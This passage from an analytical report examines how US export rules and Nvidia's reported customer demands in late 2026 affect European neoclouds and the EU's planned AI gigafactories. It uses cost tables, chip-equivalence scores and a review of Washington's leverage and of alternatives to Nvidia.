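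Nvidia has confirmed only part of this. It has disclosed possible purchase commitments of up to $32 billion to neoclouds, which take effect only if the neocloud secures financing, installs the equipment and gets Nvidia's approval. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support. Nvidia declined to comment on the customer lists and has not published such a requirement. It did not immediately respond to CNBC about the sellers' refusals. The status of the 51% requirement is less clear, because the Financial Times described it as a message from sales staff, while later reports treat it as Nvidia's stated position.

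### When these demands are stricter than the law

The following table compares the reported limits for neoclouds with a single site full of GB300 racks. It shows how many chips each could rent to Chinese companies:

| B300s at the site | US law, without a license | Nvidia's reported 51% requirement | Sellers' reported refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 147 | 0 |
| 400 | 200 | 196 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 4,900 | 0 |

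For most commercial clusters, the law is stricter than Nvidia's requirement, but not for very small ones. The sellers' refusal is stricter than both at any cluster size, and it seems to make no exception for recommender systems, although the law does.

A license might not help either. If BIS licensed Nscale to keep serving ByteDance, the rental would be legal, but Nvidia and Dell would not have to sell Nscale another rack. Nscale could challenge BIS's interpretation of the rule in its comments or in court, but that would not stop a supplier from filling other customers' orders first.

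How much this would hurt Nscale depends on which sales the sellers would refuse. If they refuse only chips that a neocloud would rent to Chinese companies, Nscale could leave ByteDance on its old B200s and order GB300s for Microsoft. If they refuse to supply any neocloud that has a Chinese customer, Nscale would have to choose between ByteDance and its much larger expansion plans. CNBC's wording suggests the narrower condition, but a cautious seller could easily apply the broader one.

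These demands can change quickly, since Nvidia does not have to publish them or wait for public comments. If sales staff state them only orally, a neocloud may find it hard to prove that it met them. European operators could therefore face a supplier's ban on Chinese tenants even in a year when BIS relaxes its rule.

### How European operators could gain

Europe's main advantage is that an ordinary delivery there needs no license, unlike one to Malaysia or Singapore. Nvidia has also reportedly asked the companies that build its servers to halt deliveries to four of the five newly added countries, all except Brazil, until it has decided how to follow the rule, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). A Japanese or American developer that had planned to train models in Malaysia now has good reason to consider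 Norway or Finland.

The rule also covers Chinese tenants in Europe, which leaves European operators with the non-Chinese demand, some of which has to stay in Asia. Singapore is about 10,000 kilometers from Frankfurt, so a signal takes at least a tenth of a second to make the round trip. That delay hardly matters for training a model but can be a nuisance for a service that has to respond instantly. By early December, there were no reports of projects moving from Southeast Asia to Europe because of the rule.

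European operators might also benefit by buying chips that others no longer want. A neocloud with an empty data hall in Finland could buy B300s from an Asian owner and avoid a wait of six months or more. It would first have to make sure nobody had exported the chips illegally.

Neoclouds with well-known customers may find it easier to get chips and loans. If Nvidia allocates chips based on who a neocloud's customers are, one that has rented a whole building to Microsoft will have much less to explain than one that rents by the hour to thousands of small companies. Neoclouds with well-known customers might get earlier deliveries or lower interest rates, but there is no evidence yet of either.

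### How European operators could lose

The most obvious loss is customers that had few other options, such as ByteDance, which helped Nscale get started. A new neocloud can still rent up to 200 B300s to such a customer without a license, and 200 would bring in about $12.6 million a year at the November price. That income would be useful but would not finance a large cluster. Jefferies estimates that the rule could cut Nvidia's worldwide data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but how much of that would have come from chips for European sites is unknown.

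European operators also have to compete with the capacity that Chinese tenants leave behind in Asia. An Asian data center that has already paid for its chips is better off renting them cheaply than leaving them idle, so it can offer low prices to European companies whose work does not require nearby servers or data storage in Europe. This competition first affects operators that rent by the hour, while neoclouds with fixed contracts are protected from it until those contracts end.

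Checking customers and monitoring tenants adds to operators' costs, though nobody has published figures. Nvidia has invested in many neoclouds that compete with one another, so a European operator may not want to give Nvidia the reported lists of its customers and how much they plan to buy, because Nvidia part-owns its rivals. The operator's contracts may also forbid sharing this information.

European neoclouds now need licenses in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but their American rivals are exempt. The exemption may be worth little in Asia for now, because Nvidia's partners aren't shipping servers there. If shipments resume, American companies could order at once.

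Nebius's shares fell 26.7% and CoreWeave's 19.9% between November 13 and the end of the month, which is weak evidence that investors expected losses from the rule. Technology shares were falling in general, and Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, although he returned later in the month. In addition, CoreWeave is an American company, and the rule does not restrict whom it serves from its data centers in the United States.

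### Two operators compared

Suppose two neoclouds each have 5,000 B300s at a site near Narvik and rent 3,000 of them to Microsoft on a long contract. The first has rented its remaining 2,000 to a Chinese AI developer, while the second rents its remainder by the hour to small European companies. Both charged the end-of-October price of $7.72 per chip per hour for these 2,000 chips, so each earned about $135 million a year from them if they were always in use.

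If BIS refuses a license, the neocloud with the Chinese tenant can still rent 200 chips to that tenant but has to find new customers for the other 1,800. At $7.19 an hour, it would earn about $8.4 million less per year from those 1,800 chips than before. The neocloud without a Chinese tenant would earn about $9.3 million less, because the lower price applies to all 2,000 chips it rents by the hour.

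The difference is how long the chips stand idle. Each month without a tenant for the 1,800 chips costs the first neocloud another $9.4 million, more than it would lose from a year of lower prices. It has until February to find new tenants, but many operators in Asia are looking for the same kind of customer. Its lender may also ask for early repayment.

The neocloud with the Chinese tenant may also be unable to order new racks if its suppliers refuse to deal with it. It could then miss any new business that comes to Europe from Southeast Asia.

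| Effect | With the Chinese tenant | Without a Chinese tenant | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License needed to continue | Yes | No | In force |
| Lower rental prices | Affected when it finds new tenants | Affected at once | Observed, but only partly due to the rule |
| Suppliers refuse new chips | Likely | Unlikely | Reported, not confirmed by Nvidia |
| Early loan repayment | Possible | Unlikely | Expected, no reported demand |
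| Cheap chips from Asia | Available if sellers accept it | Available | Chips on sale, no reported European purchases |
| Projects from Southeast Asia | Harder to serve | Possible new business | Expected, no reported moves |
| Better terms for known customers | Unlikely | Possible | Expected |
| American rivals exempt in five countries | Disadvantage | Disadvantage | In force, but Nvidia has reportedly paused shipments to four |

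The rule is almost certainly bad for the neocloud with the Chinese tenant. The neocloud without one is likely to see losses before any gains. The spare chips in Asia are already running, so their operators can compete for its customers now. A project that moves to Norway needs a building, power and perhaps a new order of GB300s, and the order alone takes up to half a year. European operators without Chinese tenants could start to benefit in the second half of 2027 if Southeast Asia remains difficult to supply and they have space for the racks.

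## Europe's own clusters and its dispute with Washington

The EU wants to help build seven AI gigafactories, large data centers where European companies, researchers and governments could train and run AI models. Most of the chips will probably be American. As of December 2026, the sites would not need US licenses to buy them, but the US government could impose a license requirement much faster than Europe could find other chips.

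### Seven sites and who pays for them

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys supercomputers, opened bidding for seven AI gigafactories on July 30, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the plan calls for €10 billion from the EU and its member states and about €20 billion from private investors. The seven sites would more than double the capacity of the 19 AI data centers in the EU's existing network, according to the Associated Press's *EU's 10-billion-euro push for AI gigafactories aims to close tech gap* (2026).

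Both reports say that each site will have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. The formal conditions in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) are less demanding. They require 100,000 chips at three large sites and 75,000 at four medium ones, measured in "H100 equivalents", so a site with newer chips needs far fewer.

Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as the possible hosts of the large sites. Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are competing for the medium ones.

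Little of the public money is certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The EU could contribute another €4 billion, but only if its budget for 2028 to 2034 provides the money.

The public money also arrives late, because the EU and national governments will buy computing time at each site over the five years after it opens. The companies behind the project must therefore raise the money for the building and the chips first, much as Nscale borrows against its contract with Microsoft. EuroHPC estimates that each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. In the first phase, a large site can expect at most €400 million from the EU and matching national funds, a tenth of the cost or less.

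The EU will pay no more than 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so a consortium must spend almost €1.2 billion on equipment to receive the full €200 million for the first phase. The smallest permitted first phase would need only about $400 million of GB300-class chips if each cost $45,600, the amount per chip that Nscale borrowed for its older B200s at Glomfjord. GB300s probably cost more than that, and networks and storage add to the cost, but a consortium that wants the full €200 million will probably have to build more than the minimum.

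Bids for the large sites were due on December 3, 2026. Bids for the medium sites are due later, on February 4, 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Each site must open within 18 months of signing its contract. A consortium that signs in mid-2027 could therefore open its site at the end of 2028. The site could reach full size a year or more after that if the next EU budget pays for the expansion.

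### A gigafactory in racks and TPP

EuroHPC gives each type of chip a score based on its speed in several number formats and its memory bandwidth. The H100 scores 1, and each chip in a GB300 rack scores 4.55. A large gigafactory therefore needs:

100,000 ÷ 4.55 ≈ 22,000 chips

That is 306 full racks. The minimum requirements for each kind of site look like this:

| Site | H100 equivalents | GB300 racks | B300 chips | TPP |
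|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, first phase | 25,000 | 77 | about 5,500 | 333 million |
| Medium, full size | 75,000 | 229 | about 16,500 | 989 million |
| Large, first phase | 40,000 | 123 | about 8,900 | 531 million |
| Large, full size | 100,000 | 306 | about 22,000 | 1.32 billion |

The gigafactories' chip counts are modest by the standards of commercial neoclouds. The 52,000 GB300s that Nscale plans for Microsoft at Narvik are equivalent to about 237,000 H100s, more than twice the size of a large gigafactory. The seven gigafactories together could meet their minimum with about 132,000 chips, while Nscale alone had 461,000 running or under contract in August 2026.

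The sites may well be larger. EuroHPC awards extra points for up to 200,000 H100 equivalents at a large site, and it asks for 150 megawatts for computing equipment unless the bidder can justify less. The 306 racks would draw only about 42 megawatts before cooling. By 2028, bidders will probably prefer Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, and 192 of those would be enough.

The scores favor the large GB300 rack over ordinary servers. A B300 in an ordinary server scores only 3.02, so a site would need about 33,100 of them to qualify. The chip scores about 50% higher in the rack, although it runs only somewhat faster there. A consortium that chooses the rack can therefore meet the minimum with a third fewer chips, but it may get less computing power than the official figure suggests.

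The AI Diffusion Rule, which the EU opposed in 2025, would have made some of these projects difficult. A large gigafactory in Portugal would have exceeded the country's three-year quota by two thirds, and a medium one in Poland or Czechia would have exceeded that country's quota by a quarter. The operators would have needed trusted status from BIS.

### US permission under the current rules

A gigafactory in any of the ten possible host countries can receive GB300 racks without a US license if its owner passes the headquarters test and is not on the Entity List. A large site could rent 200 of its 22,000 chips (less than 1%) to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau before needing a license.

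The limit could be tighter for projects that span several countries. EuroHPC allows a consortium to split a gigafactory between countries such as Germany and Greece, but the sites must work as "an integrated technical entity". BIS would probably treat them as linked data centers, so the 200-chip limit would apply to all the sites combined.

US export law conflicts with EuroHPC's tender, which says that the core infrastructure should be "immune from extraterritorial interferences", particularly from foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders. US export law applies to every Nvidia chip in Europe. Even if a consortium keeps its data and staff under European law, it can't promise that only European law will govern who may use its chips.

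### European rules on owners, suppliers and tenants

Every gigafactory must have a coordinator that is based in the EU and controlled by EU companies or citizens. The coordinator must lead the project rather than just handle the paperwork. Other participants may come from many countries, including the United States, Britain, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. Nscale, a British company, could take part in a bid but couldn't lead it. Nebius is based in the Netherlands, but to lead a bid it would also have to prove that it is under EU control.

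The EU test resembles the US headquarters test, since both trace a company's ownership to its ultimate owner. The EU also considers loans, supply contracts and dependence on large customers. A neocloud with mostly European shareholders could fail if a foreign customer or lender had enough influence over its strategy. Nvidia's investments in neoclouds and Microsoft's large contracts could therefore raise doubts about whether some bidders pass.

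The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) had asked in March for stricter rules that would exclude consortia dominated by non-European cloud companies. The forum represents more than 3,000 European AI companies. EuroHPC bars non-European cloud companies from the lead role but lets them join as partners and large customers, and they can run their share of the computing power under their own data rules. A gigafactory could therefore have a European owner and still rent much of its capacity to Microsoft.

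Each site must also check who wants to use it. A public oversight body must approve access for foreign companies that might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests, even if an American cloud company manages that part of the site. If ByteDance wanted to rent 1,000 GB300-class chips at a gigafactory, it could need approval from European officials, and the site would need a license from BIS.

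National governments have their own checks, which also cover private data centers. Since 2020, buyers from outside the EU and the European Economic Area have needed a permit from the Finnish defense ministry to buy land or buildings in Finland. European companies also need one if an owner from outside the area holds at least a tenth of the votes. Under a 2012 law, the Finnish government can also block foreign takeovers of companies important to national security.

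These laws would give Finland a say if a Chinese group wanted to buy a site in Lappeenranta or the company that ran it. They are less useful against a tenant that rents chips over a network, because it buys neither land nor shares. BIS's November rule covers this gap for large Chinese tenants, but it serves US policy, and a Finnish government might decide differently about the same tenant.

### What Washington could do to these projects

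The US government could most easily delay a gigafactory by adding its host country to the five for which BIS began requiring licenses in November 2026. The EU's ownership rule would then prevent the project's coordinator from using the exemption for US companies, because a coordinator under European control can't have an American parent. An American partner might still be able to own the chips and use the exemption.

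Waiting for a BIS license could upset the schedule even if BIS eventually granted it. GB300 servers already take 14 to 26 weeks to arrive. If BIS took another six months to grant the license, the consortium could wait up to a year for servers, out of the 18 months it has to open the site.

Priority for American buyers is a weaker threat for now. The January 2026 rule protects American orders when Nvidia sells H200s to China, and Congress has not passed the bills that would extend this protection. A shortage could still delay a European order without any change in the law, because Nvidia decides which customers to supply first. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform mentions letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, but BTW Media points out that these letters contain no orders, prices or delivery dates.

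The EU has already accepted that its access to chips may come with security conditions. In July 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that American chips would "power our AI gigafactories", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Bermingham reports in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China as part of US* that a joint statement the following month mentioned $40 billion in purchases of American AI chips, as well as standards to prevent technology from reaching "destinations of concern". At the Glomfjord price, $40 billion would buy almost 880,000 chips, more than six times the seven gigafactories' minimum requirement. Private companies would therefore have to make most of the purchases.

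Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) describes an EU promise to match US security requirements. CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic policy, warned that such terms could bring back the unequal treatment of the AI Diffusion Rule in another form, by granting access to individual sites that Washington trusted. This had not happened by December 2026, and ordinary European buyers still needed no security approval from BIS. The conditions for G42 and Humain in the Gulf show what such an approval might involve, and the Chip Security Act would also require chip tracking.

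The United States has power over a site that is already operating because it controls spare parts and software. If BIS put the operator on the Entity List, suppliers would need a license even for replacement chips and controlled software. The existing chips would keep running, but the operator would have trouble repairing them.

The effect could appear quickly in a large cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a gigafactory with 22,000 chips would have about 2,000 such faults a year. Many would need only a restart, but the operator would slowly use up its spare parts. BIS has used this kind of power against a large company before. In April 2018, it cut off the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE from American suppliers, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The ban ended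 in July after a settlement.

These powers differ in how far Washington has used them:

| Measure | Legal power today | Use elsewhere | Use on European data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for the host country | Yes | Five countries in November 2026 | In the AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced |
| Priority for American buyers | Only for certain sales to China | H200 rule of January 2026 | None |
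| Security conditions | Yes, as part of a license | Microsoft in the UAE, G42, Humain | Agreed in principle in 2025, no general requirement |
| Cutting off parts and software | Yes, through blacklisting or an export ban | ZTE in 2018 | No reported case |
| Limits on Chinese tenants | Yes | Worldwide outside the United States | In force, and Nscale needs a license |

A general ban on chips for a gigafactory in Germany or Spain is unlikely, since the Trump administration wants Europe to buy American technology. A dispute over one tenant or owner is more likely. The administration could also threaten new license requirements during trade talks. Even if it never introduced them, the threat might worry a bank lending for several years.

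### European doubts about the US-led alliance

Pax Silica is a US-led alliance meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. The EU joined in June 2026, according to Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed it. Helberg counts 24 member countries, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The European Commission described the alliance's declaration as a political statement without legal force. French critics called the alliance an attempt to "colonize Europe".

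EuroHPC lets foreign companies qualify for the EU's gigafactory projects in several ways, one of which is their country's membership in Pax Silica. The EU therefore relies partly on an American list of partners to decide which foreign companies may build data centers it describes as sovereign.

In November, the US government tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries complained about vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They also disagreed with the United States over the term "superintelligence".

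Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration in the middle of the month. That is fewer than half the members Helberg had counted in June. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million, too little to pay for even one gigafactory. The current chip rules don't make a country's access depend on whether it signed, so European governments could refuse the wider pact without losing access to GB300s, at least for now.

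### The message of November 30 and Europe's bargaining power

The dispute over the MATCH Act is more serious because the bill would bind European companies. It would hold ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, to the same restrictions on China as its American competitors. EU trade ministers discussed the bill in Brussels on November 30, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joining by video. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch government's objections, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Afterwards, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

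Šefčovič also said that European export controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". That may be true of physical goods and still not satisfy Washington. When ByteDance rented chips from Nscale in Norway, which is outside the EU, no chips entered China. A similar rental in Finland, an EU member, would not count as leakage if the term covers only physical exports, but BIS restricted this kind of access in November.

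ASML gives Europe some bargaining power over the supply of AI chips. It is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest features of advanced chips. The Dutch government controls exports of these machines, so in theory it could restrict them in response to American limits on Nvidia chips. But if TSMC made fewer chips as a result, Europe would be hurt almost as soon as the United States, because it would receive fewer too. ASML also depends on American components, including the light sources in its most advanced machines.

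The EU could more realistically bargain with cooperation on China. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) says that China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue and might retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing machines in China. Reiners sees room for a deal if EU countries do more to reduce their own dependence on China. In return, the EU could ask for a lasting promise that its members won't need licenses for AI chips. There is no sign that Washington has offered one, and the House included the MATCH Act in its final defense bill nine days after the ministers' meeting.

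### Alternatives to Nvidia

AMD is the most practical alternative for a European buyer. EuroHPC's scores suggest that AMD's newest chip is close to Nvidia's:

| Chip | EuroHPC score | Chips needed for a large gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 4.55 | about 22,000 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 7.26 | about 13,800 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | about 43,100 |
| AMD MI455X | 6.80 | about 14,700 |
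| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | about 29,900 |

EuroHPC calculates these scores from manufacturers' specifications, not from tests with real AI models. The scores leave out software and the connections between chips, where Nvidia has a strong position. A buyer could still use AMD to get a better price or an earlier delivery, but not to escape US export rules.

Google's chips have the same legal problem and would make a consortium more commercially dependent on its supplier. A consortium that built its site around them would rely on Google for the hardware and much of the software, and Google, as a cloud company, might also compete for the same customers. Qualcomm, which has also signed a letter of intent, is American as well.

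European designs would in principle be more independent. Axelera in the Netherlands and VSORA in France, for example, are developing AI chips, but mainly for running finished models. EuroHPC encourages bidders to introduce European chips in the second phase if the bidders consider the chips mature enough. The Commission proposed a Chips Act 2.0 and a Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026, according to the industry association SEMI Europe (2026). Neither proposal can provide 22,000 competitive chips by 2028.

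Even an advanced chip designed in Europe would probably remain subject to the EAR, because the factory making it would use American machines. Moving production from Taiwan to Germany would not change this unless the German factory could operate without those machines. A European design would still have a practical advantage, because its designer could provide repairs and software without relying on an American company. Washington would then have to put pressure on a European supplier, which might have its own government's support.

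Chinese accelerators offer the least protection from the United States, because of BIS's May 2025 warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. A European neocloud that bought them could find it harder to get Nvidia chips later. Chinese accelerators are also hardly an option for a gigafactory, because the EU wants hardware from Europe or like-minded countries.

### Independence or closer alignment

Supporters of technological independence can point to two US government decisions. In January 2025, the government planned quotas for 17 EU members, and in June 2026 it cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models for 18 days. A Commission report quoted by the Associated Press found that the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American, and warned that this dependence would "carry risks to service continuity". A hospital or ministry that relies on an American model in an American cloud has few ways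 to prepare for an order cutting off its access.

The case for aligning with Washington is that Europe needs computing power now and only American companies can supply enough of it. Unlike buyers in Malaysia and the Gulf, European buyers can currently get Nvidia's best chips without a license. If the EU accepted common security standards, Washington would have less reason to end this access. Developers who waited for a competitive European chip could fall further behind, and their customers would probably use American models in the meantime.

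Aligning with US controls also has costs. If Europe copied the restrictions, Beijing could retaliate, as it did in 2025 with rare earth controls that also hurt European companies. Reiners argues that Europe benefits from Chinese competition with the leading American AI developers, so it has less interest than Washington in holding back Chinese AI. Alignment also might not protect Europe for long, since Poland and Estonia were subject to the quotas despite being close US allies.

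The first gigafactories cannot realistically do without American chips. The consortia can decide who owns the site, who runs it, where the data goes and whether a European technician can repair the machines. These decisions would help if an American cloud company withdrew or a US order cut off a particular AI model, because the site could keep running other models. They would help much less if BIS restricted the chips themselves. A large store of spare parts would give an operator more time in that case, but the operator would have to buy hardware that might soon be outdated.

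EuroHPC's timetable gives sites time to become more independent. EuroHPC wants each site to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software within four years of opening, or around the end of 2032 for a site that opens in late 2028. By then, the first chips will be old, and the operator will have to choose a supplier again. If its software runs only on Nvidia chips, even a good European processor may come too late to be useful.
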